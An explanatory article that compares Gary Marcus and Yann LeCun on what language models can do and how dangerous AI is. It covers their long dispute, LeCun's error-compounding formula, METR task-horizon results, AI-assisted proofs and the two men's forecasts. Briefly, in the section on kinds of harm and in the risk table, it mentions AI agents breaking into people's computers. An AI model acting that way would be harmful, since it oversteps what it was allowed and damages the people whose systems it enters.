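# Doubting AI's capabilities and doubting its risks: Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun

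## Who Marcus and LeCun are and what the two kinds of skepticism mean

Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, both longtime professors at New York University (NYU), are two of the best-known scientific critics of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Both think companies will not build human-level intelligence by making these models bigger. But they reach nearly opposite conclusions about AI's dangers. Marcus wants governments to regulate AI soon, while LeCun thinks many of the warnings are overblown and opposes rules on AI research.

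Marcus is a cognitive scientist who studied children's language before turning to AI. He took his doctorate at MIT in 1993 under the psychologist Steven Pinker, and in his early work he studied why children say "breaked" and "goed", errors that seem to come from applying a rule, since few adults talk that way. In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, he argued that a mind needs symbols and rules as well as networks that learn from examples. He then founded a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016. *NYU's Gary Marcus is an Artificial Intelligence Contrarian* (Joyner, 2017) credits him with launching Uber's AI laboratory. Marcus left Uber in March 2017 and two years later started a robotics company, Robust.AI, with the roboticist Rodney Brooks. He is now professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at NYU, and the public knows him mostly through his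 newsletter and his books, including *Rebooting AI* (2019, with the NYU computer scientist Ernest Davis) and *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024).

LeCun, a French-American computer scientist, has spent his career on the technique that Marcus criticizes. He earned a doctorate in Paris in 1987, spent a year with Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, and then went to Bell Labs, where he led the development of networks that could read handwriting and helped build a widely used check-reading system. He joined NYU in 2003 and still holds a chair there. In 2013 he became the first director of Facebook's AI research laboratory, and later chief AI scientist of the company, by then called Meta. LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning. He left Meta at the end of 2025. Olson (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over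 AI Godfather*, took his departure as a sign of how far the company had turned to copying ChatGPT. He now chairs Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), a Paris company that he co-founded in December 2025.

### The basic terms

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, each of which adds up the numbers it receives and passes on a result. It resembles a brain only loosely. In *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus says it has "some of the flavor" of a real brain but little of the complexity. Engineers train the network on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. They measure how wrong its answers are and repeatedly make small changes to the strength of the connections between units to reduce the error. Deep learning is this method applied to networks with many layers.

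A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Its training rewards likely text, which is not always true, so it sometimes produces fluent statements that are false or invented, called hallucinations. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or using websites. Most agents today have an LLM at their core. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. LeCun dislikes the term and prefers "human-level AI".

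Marcus has argued for most of his career that AI should combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, in what he calls hybrid or neurosymbolic systems. Symbol manipulation is the style of computing used in algebra and ordinary programs, where a rule such as x + 0 = x holds for any value of x, including values nobody has tried before.

### The quarrel up to 2022

Marcus and LeCun started out as friends. In 2017 they debated at NYU, with the philosopher David Chalmers as moderator. Marcus, in *Some things @GaryMarcus might say*, calls the evening "very civilized". He opened with a list of points on which they agreed, which LeCun had approved earlier that day, and afterward they had a good-humored dinner. They disagreed about innate structure, meaning whatever designers build into a system before it has learned anything. In *open letter responding to yann lecun*, Marcus recalls LeCun arguing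 that a network needed none. This is one side's recollection, and it is slightly at odds with LeCun's best-known work, the convolutional network, which he used to read handwriting. Such a network applies the same small detector to every part of an image, and, as Marcus often points out, engineers build in that arrangement before training begins.

On January 2, 2018, Marcus posted a paper, *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*. He argued that deep learning needed too much data, had trouble with reasoning, and would have to be combined with other techniques to reach AGI. He still saw it as a useful tool, comparing it to a power screwdriver that has to be used alongside hammers and pliers. LeCun dismissed the paper on Twitter as "mostly wrong", and their friendship ended.

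The argument that followed was more heated than their difference of opinion seems to justify. In a November 2018 exchange covered by The Next Web (2018), Marcus wrote that he would eat his hat if someone showed him a deep network that could "invent math and astronomy". Two days later LeCun wrote that since deep learning existed and AGI did not, it was obvious to everyone that "we are missing something", and that deep learning would be part of the solution. Read literally, the two positions are compatible, because a technique can be part of the solution and also one tool among many. They disagreed about whether symbols were the missing part, as Marcus thought and LeCun did not.

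The argument continued through 2019 and drew in much of the field. *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described it as part of a feud more than half a century old between symbolists, who think rule-based methods are crucial to intelligence, and connectionists, who expect intelligence to emerge from enough artificial neurons with the right training. Marcus complained of an "imperialist" attitude among deep learning's supporters and pressed LeCun to choose a side. That year he also began to criticize LLMs, starting with GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI. He thought such models had no stable picture of how events unfold. LeCun told Marcus he was fighting a rear-guard battle. In December Marcus debated Bengio instead, and that conversation was civil.

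In March 2022 Marcus published an essay in *Nautilus* magazine called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning answered in *Noema* that summer. They wrote that critics had repeatedly been wrong to predict deep learning's failure, so it seemed wise "not to mistake hurdles for walls". Marcus thought this was weak induction, like the reasoning that had recently driven up start-up valuations before they fell. He also noted that LeCun and Browning accepted that human-like AI needs symbol manipulation and disputed only where it comes from. They expected a network to learn it, while Marcus suspected that designers would have to build in some of it. Marcus thought their strongest remaining differences were over how much innate structure a system requires and how much existing human knowledge it should start from. Marcus and LeCun both wanted machines with common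 sense and richer models of the world, and neither thought that more data and computing power would be enough.

### The dispute over credit

Once their views were this close, the two men began to argue about who had held them first. In June 2022, LeCun had posted a long position paper on how machines might learn to understand the world. In a September interview, ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, he called the leading lines of research, including LLMs, "necessary but not sufficient". Marcus (2022) replied the next day in *How New are Yann LeCun’s “New” Ideas?* with seven pairs of quotations meant to show that he had said nearly all of it before, most of it in the paper that LeCun had called mostly wrong.

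Some pairs match more closely than others. In the closest, LeCun said that the field had built a ladder when it wanted to go to the moon, an image Marcus had used about Hinton's work in *The New Yorker* in 2012. But Marcus had introduced even that image as a paraphrase of an old parable. Other pairs share only a topic. Almost any researcher since the 1950s could have said, as LeCun did, that AI systems "need to be able to reason." LeCun's reactions over the years help Marcus's case more. He rejected Marcus's criticism of deep learning in 2018 and of LLMs in 2019, but by 2022 he was making points much like both without mentioning Marcus.

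LeCun told ZDNET that he was "not claiming any priority" on most of his paper, and that he had been saying in talks for seven or eight years that the standard ways of training networks could not reproduce the learning seen in animals and people. His "missing something" remark of 2018 fits that account. He also said that Marcus "has never contributed anything to AI" and had never written a peer-reviewed paper on the subject. The second claim was wrong, and ZDNET added a list of five papers that Marcus had sent in.

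The insults reflect two different ideas of what earns credit. LeCun had told Marcus on Twitter that a person gets credit for a solution by proposing one, and in the ZDNET interview he listed the steps involved: having an idea, making it work on a toy problem and then on a real one, explaining it, and deploying it. By that standard, someone who foresees a failure has not contributed much. Marcus was applying the ordinary scholarly rule that authors cite people who made the point earlier, whether or not those people built anything. By that rule, his complaint about LLMs looks fair. His claim to credit for the wider program is weaker, because most of it is older than either man's work on it.

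Marcus's complaint has grown harsher over time. In 2022 he wrote that he would not accuse LeCun of plagiarism, since LeCun had probably reached his conclusions honestly. In the later open letter, he listed his grievances but ended by saying that the two "should be allies". In November 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* published an admiring profile of LeCun, and Marcus accused him of "plagiarism of ideas" in *the false glorification of yann lecun*. He also extended the charge to convolutional networks, naming Kunihiko Fukushima and Wei Zhang as neglected forerunners.

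LeCun was criticizing LLMs before ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022. Marcus wrote in 2025 that LeCun turned sharply against them only after ChatGPT had overshadowed Meta's own work, but Marcus's own essay of September 2022 quoted LeCun and Browning as writing that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". LeCun may well have grown more outspoken after ChatGPT, and Marcus notes that LeCun was still praising one of Meta's language models that November.

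Some of the 2026 exchanges have been milder. When LeCun's break with Meta became public gossip in January, Marcus wrote in *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun* that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did not know more about AI than LeCun did, and that LeCun was right to leave. He doubted that LeCun's new company would succeed, partly because LeCun's "world models" (internal models of how things behave) lack the explicit knowledge that Marcus thinks a world model needs. In April LeCun faced a similar complaint on behalf of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. DeSegur, in *The Eighty-Year Argument*, quotes his answer: "I did not 'invent' world models, and neither did Juergen." LeCun traced the idea to engineers who worked on control theory around 1960. Marcus also credits earlier work, tracing the idea to the 1950s and Herbert Simon.

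### Doubt about abilities and doubt about harm

People call both Marcus and LeCun "AI skeptics", but the label covers two different kinds of doubt. Capability skepticism is doubt that AI systems, or a particular way of building them, can do what people claim, either now or soon. Risk skepticism is doubt that AI will cause a particular kind of serious harm, however capable it is. Both come in degrees that are easy to confuse.

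Skeptics of AI's abilities may doubt that the models now on sale can reliably do what their makers advertise. They may argue that no amount of extra data and computing power will bring LLMs to human-level intelligence, however useful the models become. Or they may doubt that any machine will reach that level soon, including designs that nobody has built yet. Someone can reject the LLM approach and still expect another to succeed. LeCun, for example, founded a company because he thinks a different design can reach human-level intelligence.

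Evidence can settle one of these questions and leave another open. In November 2026 the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproved since 1859, and the proof-checking program Lean verified it. This is strong evidence against doubts about what today's systems can do, at least in mathematics. Marcus handled it badly, passing on a commentator's false claims to have refuted the proof, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he had boosted a "crackpot claim". The proof is less direct evidence about whether LLMs can match the full range of human abilities, since a system could be superb at mathematics and still fail at things a child can do. Still, it makes it harder than it was in 2022 to defend confident predictions that progress will hit a wall.

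People can doubt that AI will cause harm of three different sizes. Present harm is damage from systems already in use, such as false information or an agent breaking into someone's computers. A catastrophe is death or disruption on a very large scale that many people would survive. Extinction is the death of everyone. Catastrophe and extinction differ more than everyday talk suggests, and someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched may still consider a catastrophe plausible.

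Several entries below rest on sources not yet mentioned. LeCun discusses harm in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, and NYU (2026) reports his remarks to *The New York Times* about LLMs. Marcus set out his view of harm in a March 2023 essay, "AI risk ≠ AGI risk", and his doubts that superintelligence is imminent in *The New York Times* in September 2025.

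| The man doubts that... | Marcus | LeCun |
|---|---|---|
| today's systems can do what is claimed for them | Yes: "huge doubts about LLMs" (January 2026) | Yes, on understanding the physical world (January 2026) |
| the LLM approach leads to human-level intelligence | Yes: scaling will not do it (November 2025) | Yes: a "dead end" (January 2026) |
| any machine will get there soon | Yes: imminent superintelligence is a "fever dream" (September 2025) | In part: not by scaling LLMs, and not within two years (spring 2025) |
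| AI does serious harm now | No: unreliable AI in wide use is his chief worry (March 2023) | Largely: agent incidents are "totally preventable" (October 2026) |
| AI could cause a catastrophe | No: misuse of mediocre systems could kill many people (March 2023) | Largely: many of the risks are overblown (October 2026) |
| AI could cause extinction | Yes, for the near term (March 2023) | Yes: not worried "at all" (October 2026) |

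Some of these entries are less certain than others. Marcus's statements on harm date from before agents were widely used. LeCun's two-year forecast runs until spring 2027 and is about LLMs, so it only partly shows what he expects from other designs. "Overblown" is Forlini's summary of his view and may oversimplify it, since LeCun accepts some risks and some rules.

LeCun has higher long-run hopes for machines than Marcus does but fears them less, though one might expect the people who fear AI to be those who think it will become very powerful. Marcus signed the open letter of March 2023 that asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Neither man expects AI to cause human extinction soon, and they agree that language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. They disagree about policy, with Marcus asking for regulators and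 LeCun warning against regulating research.

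## What each man says language models cannot do

Marcus and LeCun have different reasons for expecting language models to fall short of human intelligence. Marcus thinks a network learns the cases in its training data, and others close to them, without learning the rule behind them. He also thinks it has no record of facts to consult. LeCun thinks text holds too little information about the physical world, and that a system which writes one word at a time without a plan will sooner or later go wrong. Their reasons lead to different predictions, and progress in 2025 and 2026 has counted against some much more than others.

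### Marcus on unfamiliar cases

One of Marcus's favorite examples is a 1998 experiment in which he trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers. This is about the simplest function there is, since the output equals the input. He trained the networks only on even numbers. They could copy some new even numbers but failed systematically on odd ones, as he recalled in an interview with Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path*.

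The network was trained only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, so the correct last digit was always 0. A network that always puts 0 in the last place makes no errors there, so training never corrects it. Given the odd number 1011, it answers 1010. A person who saw the same examples would probably guess that the task was to copy, and would copy the final 1. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so the person relies on something beyond the data, which Marcus thinks is the ability to hold a rule with a variable in it.

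He says the general problem is that networks are good at interpolating between known cases and bad at extrapolating beyond them. He also borrows a distinction from philosophy between the intension of a term such as "even number", which is its abstract meaning, and its extension, which is the list of all the even numbers. He thinks networks work only with lists, and that this explains why chatbots given puzzles about ferrying people and animals across a river produced answers that looked like the standard solution but had absurd extra steps. He argues that the models had seen many such puzzles but had no real representation of a man or a boat.

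A chatbot of 2026 can copy an odd number, and can write a program that copies any number. This does not refute the 1998 result, because the text used to train the chatbot is full of odd numbers. The design has also changed since Marcus's small networks, which had separate connections for each digit, so what they learned about one digit did not carry over to the others. The transformer, the type of network behind today's LLMs, applies the same connections at every position in a text. Engineers built that sharing in, which fits Marcus's long-standing view that learning needs some structure in advance, though it falls well short of the symbols he wants.

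It has become hard to test Marcus's claim about how far a modern model can get from its training data before it breaks down. When a model trained on much of the internet solves a problem, a critic can usually suppose that something similar was in the data. Marcus's 2014 "comprehension challenge" avoids this problem by having an AI system watch a film that nobody has seen before and explain why the characters acted as they did, or why a line is funny. He told Hoffmann that LLMs might get this partly right some of the time, but far less reliably than the average person. He used the example again in May 2026 but gave no test results.

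Scott Alexander disputed the reasoning behind such tests in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling*. He reads Marcus as arguing that a system with a model of the world would never make certain ridiculous mistakes, so a system that makes them must lack one. Alexander doubts that people have world models in such a clean sense. He thinks human thought is a tangle of patterns that comes close to a proper model when it works well, and that a bigger network might come close in the same way. If he is right, a silly mistake is evidence of a poor approximation, which more training might improve, and only weak evidence that the system lacks a necessary component.

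### Hallucination and what symbols would add

A language model once falsely stated that Marcus had a pet chicken called Henrietta. In *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*, Marcus guesses that the model wrongly recombined pieces of information about Gary Oswalt, an illustrator who had worked on a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*.

The guess illustrates Marcus's account of hallucination. Training rewards likely text and does not create a record about Gary Marcus that would show whether he has pets. When a user asks for a biography, the model produces words that tend to go together in biographies. It produces true and false sentences by the same process and has no separate record to check them against. Marcus thinks this is also why instructions don't fix the problem. In December 2025, at an event covered in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, he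 complained that people tell the models not to hallucinate "and they hallucinate anyway".

This argument explains well why such errors happen and why they are hard to trace, but it is less good at predicting how often they happen. The connections in a large network also hold many correct associations, which is why models answer most ordinary factual questions correctly, and the argument sets no lower limit on the error rate. Marcus must also claim that the rate will stay too high for serious use, and testing that claim requires measurement.

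Marcus's remedy is a system in which facts are "first-class citizens", as he puts it in *Humans versus Machines*. A program with explicit records can look up a fact, correct it in one place and show where it came from. One with explicit rules can apply a principle to any case that fits, which an LLM trained on biased text may fail to do. He compares the combination of an LLM and classical AI to Daniel Kahneman's picture of the human mind, in which a fast, reflexive part resembles the LLM and a slow, deliberate part resembles classical AI. He told Hoffmann that joining the two "might get us part of the way there".

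Companies already use a modest version of this called retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of documents and the model writes its answer from the results. Communications of the ACM's *Language models wrestle with gaps in understanding* describes the method as in wide commercial use. The facts are in an explicit store, as Marcus would like, but a neural network still writes the sentences and can get the facts wrong.

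Some experimental evidence supports going further. In their 2026 project *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program with no neural network and tried it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. When they combined it with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, the two scored 31.53%, better than either alone. The low cost is striking, but the gain from combining them is weaker evidence for Marcus, since combining two different systems often helps whether or not one of them is symbolic.

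### LeCun on text and the physical world

LeCun starts from the training data. In talks since 2024, he has often made a rough comparison between the amount of text a language model trains on and the amount of visual data a young child takes in. A large language model of the time had trained on about 20 trillion bytes of text, which would take a person well over 100,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 20 million bytes a second, the child has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, more than fifty times as much as the model.

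The comparison is vivid but loose, because one moment of vision is nearly the same as the next and most of those bytes add little. People who are blind from birth take in far less and still grow up to reason perfectly well. LeCun's better argument is that text leaves out what people learn from handling objects, since writers seldom state what every reader already knows.

He pushed that argument too far in January 2022. On Lex Fridman's podcast, he said that if someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too, and that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. By 2023, chatbots were correctly answering questions about such situations. Text evidently contains more about the physical world than LeCun supposed, at least enough to answer questions about it. That doesn't settle whether it contains enough to control a robot's hand.

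His company, AMI Labs, says in *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) that systems that learn by predicting the future in full detail have been "astonishingly successful" with language but do badly with data from cameras and other sensors, because so much of that data is unpredictable. A language model can handle uncertainty about the next word by giving a probability to every word in its finite vocabulary, but nobody can list all the possible next frames of a video. If a car might turn left or right, a network that has to produce a single frame tends to produce a blur of both. It also gets penalized for missing details that no one could foresee, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree.

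As an alternative, LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Suppose x is the first part of a video and y is what comes next. A network called an encoder condenses x into a set of numbers, the representation s_x, and a second encoder condenses y into s_y. A third network, the predictor, predicts s_y from s_x. Training reduces the difference between the predicted s_y and the one the second encoder produced. Because the system doesn't have to reconstruct the video, the encoders can leave out details such as the leaves on a tree and keep information about a car. Where several futures are possible, an extra variable lets the predictor produce a different s_y for each.

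If both encoders gave the same numbers for every input, the predictions would be perfect but the representations would be useless. LeCun's training objective therefore also rewards representations that preserve information about their inputs. These aims are hard to balance because the encoders must discard what is unpredictable but keep what matters.

LeCun's proposed machine would also use its predictions to plan. It would suggest a sequence of actions, predict the results with its world model, and score those results with a cost function. It would then adjust the actions to lower the cost, carry out the first of them, and plan again. LeCun would also use the cost function to limit the machine's behavior. He wants the system to plan at several levels, from a broad plan down to detailed movements. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he added consistent memory to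 the requirements and said he avoids the term AGI because human intelligence is itself "quite specialized".

An ordinary LLM writes one word at a time and does not go back to change earlier words. The contrast was sharper in 2022, since newer models write long drafts, try different approaches and review their work before they answer. That is a kind of search, although it happens in text rather than in a learned model of the physical world.

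LeCun has never presented his design as finished. In an interview with ZDNET, he compared his 2022 paper to an account of the basic principles of rockets without the construction details. AMI Labs does not expect to have a product to sell for around five years, according to the encyclopedia entry *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs*. For now, researchers can test his criticisms of LLMs far more easily than his claims for his alternative.

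### How errors add up

LeCun's most quoted argument against LLMs is a short piece of arithmetic, which he began showing on slides in 2023. An LLM builds its answer step by step. Let e be the probability that any one step takes the answer off course, and assume that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. An answer of n steps is then right only if all n steps are right, which has probability

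(1 − e)^n.

The chance that an answer is right shrinks exponentially as the number of steps, n, grows. If the error rate per step, e, is 0.001, an answer of 1,000 steps is right about 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 steps about 0.005% of the time. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix the problem without a major redesign.

The same formula has a more hopeful side. To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, set (1 − e)^n = 1/2 and solve for n:

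n = ln 2 / −ln(1 − e) ≈ 0.69/e.

With e = 0.001, that is about 693 steps, and with e = 0.0005 it is about 1,386. So even if LeCun is right about how errors accumulate, halving the error rate doubles the length of task that a model can manage, and exponential decay rules out longer tasks only if the error rate stops falling.

His assumptions are also doubtful. Suppose the model still averages one error per thousand steps, but makes none on half of its tasks and two per thousand steps on the other half. It then completes about half of its 10,000-step tasks, whereas the simple formula gives 0.005%. Or suppose errors are independent, but the model catches and repairs nine out of ten. The effective error rate falls to one in 10,000 steps, and success at 10,000 steps rises to 37%. Dependence between errors can also lower the success rate, since a model that overlooks a mistake may build on it.

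*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, reports results for an agent based on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every task had the same error rate per minute of human work, the chance of six successes in a row on a task of this length would be at most about 7%, and the chance of six failures would be even lower. The errors were evidently concentrated in particular tasks, which counts against a single fixed e. This fits Marcus's view better than LeCun's, because the model seems to have lacked something that certain tasks required.

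Models also got better at repairing their mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's first paper on the subject, attributed the growth in the length of tasks models could complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. LeCun's formula doesn't account for such corrections, as when a programming agent runs its code, sees a test fail and changes the code.

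### The record on long tasks

METR's main measure is the time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do a large set of tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. AI agents then try the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which an agent should succeed half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed half the time on tasks that take the professionals two hours, though it usually finishes them much sooner.

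In spring 2025 the best models had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. By early 2026 the pace had surprised even METR's own staff. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had guessed in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. A model released soon afterward already had a horizon of about 12 hours, although the uncertainty ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned that its task set was unreliable above 16 hours, so it added harder tasks. Using these, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours in November, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

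The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

These results count against LeCun's original error argument. In his terms, the horizon doubling every 3.6 months means that the error rate halves just as often, though the models still produce text step by step. He could answer, correctly, that agents which test their own code are no longer the bare language models on his slides. But he had said the fault was in the design, and engineers have worked around it without adopting the one he proposed.

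In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, his response to METR's graph of May 2026, Marcus objected that a 50% success rate is a low bar when the central weakness of these systems is reliability. If errors were independent, as LeCun's formula assumes, a model that completed 27-hour tasks half the time would reach 99% only on tasks of about 23 minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend. If that trend holds, models will still become reliable at long tasks, but later than the 50% horizon suggests. Marcus thinks trends like this usually break, and compares people who extend them indefinitely to someone who expects a baby to keep doubling in weight until college.

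He also pointed out that the graph covers only software work, and evidence from November partly supports him. METR had added tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports the results. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the horizons inferred from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. METR itself warns that its tasks are less messy than most paid work.

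Even so, a gap of 33 times is only about five doublings. If horizons on real work grew as fast as METR's, they would reach the level that benchmarks imply today in about a year and a half, although the benchmark figures would still be 33 times higher by then. Naam says that the gap is widening, and that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations had implied. Marcus's case depends more on whether that slower growth lasts than on the size of the gap at any one time.

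### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics is where the models have gone furthest beyond what either man led people to expect. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On October 6, it released a wide range of further results from an unreleased model. On November 20, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which govern how the prime numbers are spread out. The same day, Alpöge and the NYU mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

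Hardly anyone had expected the Riemann proof. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier, forecasters still expected it in 2035. Aaronson (2026) chose the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* to make fun of people who still use "stochastic parrots", a well-known put-down of language models.

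The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers the next day, and it passed. On LeCun's formula, a proof this long would have an even chance of being right only if the error rate were about one in 25 million lines. Claude doesn't need to write that accurately, because it can retry a step as many times as it takes when a checker rejects it. Communications of the ACM describes this loop in an earlier Lean system, and reports that the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati expects similar methods to work for planning and for writing programs, though the tools would need adapting to each use. They would not suit chatbots well.

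Marcus's argument relies heavily on the role of the proof checker, Lean. Two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that it should not change people's minds about general intelligence. He noted that Alpöge, an outstanding mathematician, had guided the work for months. Lean is also a symbolic system, he pointed out, and so is mathlib, the library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built for it over years. Few other fields have anything like them. He compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov in 1997, a feat of brute force that led to little else. He had been more open-minded about OpenAI's October release. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, wrote that the new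 system might be a real step toward AGI or just a clever use of Lean with no wider value, and that OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to tell.

Part of this is right. Marcus predicted in 2024 that methods relying on verification would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far they have. Combining a neural network with a formal checker is also neurosymbolic in the ordinary sense of the word, and he had been recommending such combinations for decades while much of the field ignored him.

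But Marcus gives the symbolic half too much credit. Lean can tell a valid step from an invalid one. It does not normally come up with the strategy for a hard proof, and mathematicians had used it for years without settling the Riemann hypothesis. The new elements were the model and the person guiding it. The 1998 argument also gives reason to expect a network to struggle here, because no proof of the hypothesis existed for it to imitate. Marcus can reply that the proof may consist of many familiar moves in an unfamiliar order, and that no one has yet found a new technique in it. But if that counts as interpolation, interpolation can do much more than his early examples suggested.

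Marcus's definition of neurosymbolic AI is also a problem. If it includes any LLM that runs code or uses a checker, it includes nearly every successful agent, and he can credit each success to neurosymbolic AI while blaming the failures on LLMs. He used to argue more specifically that designers would have to build symbols into the reasoning system itself. In most 2026 systems, a large neural network writes symbols and passes them to outside tools, much as a person uses a calculator. This is closer to the view of LeCun and Browning, who in 2022 expected networks to learn to handle symbols.

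LeCun's defense lies outside mathematics. In July 2026 he pointed to robots and self-driving cars as the places where AI still lags. The argument goes back to his position paper, where he asked how a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice when machines need enormous amounts of data and still fall short. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, so he can no longer say that machines cannot drive, but his point about learning remains. The taxis depend on years of data and engineering, and no robot can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and pick up the work as quickly as a new employee. A proof about prime numbers is almost no evidence of how quickly machines can learn such tasks, so this part of LeCun's case has held up better in 2026 than his formula.

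### Forecasts and bets

Both men have made predictions specific enough to check. In 2022 Marcus offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2029, and suggested five tests: following a film, following a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Musk did not take the bet. In December 2024 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, accepted a later one, which he wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing Oscar-caliber screenplays and making Nobel-caliber discoveries, so Marcus could still win even if AI does several of the easier ones.

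At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, LeCun predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would use today's kind of LLM as the central part of an AI system.

| Forecast or bet | Made | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus: would eat his hat if a deep network could "invent math and astronomy" | November 2018 | Disputed: AI has proved major theorems, with human guidance and symbolic tools, but has not founded a field |
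| LeCun: no model trained on text will learn that an object moves with the table under it | January 2022 | Failed |
| Marcus: deep learning is "hitting a wall" | March 2022 | Failed as a forecast of stalled progress; open as a claim that scaling alone will not produce AGI |
| Marcus: no AGI by the end of 2029 | 2022 | Open; Musk never accepted the bet |
| LeCun: errors pile up in long answers, and only a major redesign can fix it | 2023 | Failed where a computer can check the work; less clear elsewhere |
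| Marcus: verification will help mathematics more than other fields | 2024 | Held so far |
| Marcus against Brundage: AI will manage fewer than eight of ten tasks | December 2024 | Open until the end of 2027 |
| LeCun: nobody sensible will build AI systems around today's kind of LLM within five years | January 2025 | Open until January 2030; most agents still have one at their core |
| LeCun: scaling LLMs will not give human-level AI within two years | Spring 2025 | Open until spring 2027 |

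Marcus would dispute the failure in the third row, since he says that his 2022 essay was about the limits of pure scaling and that recent gains came from other techniques. But the essay's title was broader than that, and most readers took it literally. He has since made at least one forecast whose result is easier to judge. In May 2026 he wrote that Claude Mythos, then Anthropic's strongest model, would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how much online freelance work an AI system can complete.

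## Marcus's argument that unreliable systems are dangerous now

In March 2023, Marcus surprised people who knew him as a critic of language models by warning about the dangers of AI. He had just signed the letter asking for a pause in training the strongest systems, and had backed Geoffrey Hinton, who had said it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. One colleague asked whether the letter would create unjustified fears of superintelligence. Marcus replied in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that his beliefs had not changed. He still thought LLMs had little to do with AGI, but they worried him because of what he called "MAI risk", the risk from mediocre AI, which is unreliable but has a huge number of users and growing access to the world.

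His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Language models make errors that their users cannot predict.
2. Very large numbers of people use them.
3. Companies are giving them access to other software and, through it, to people and money.
4. Criminals and propagandists can make use of them even when they make errors.
5. Therefore AI can do serious harm without being superintelligent.

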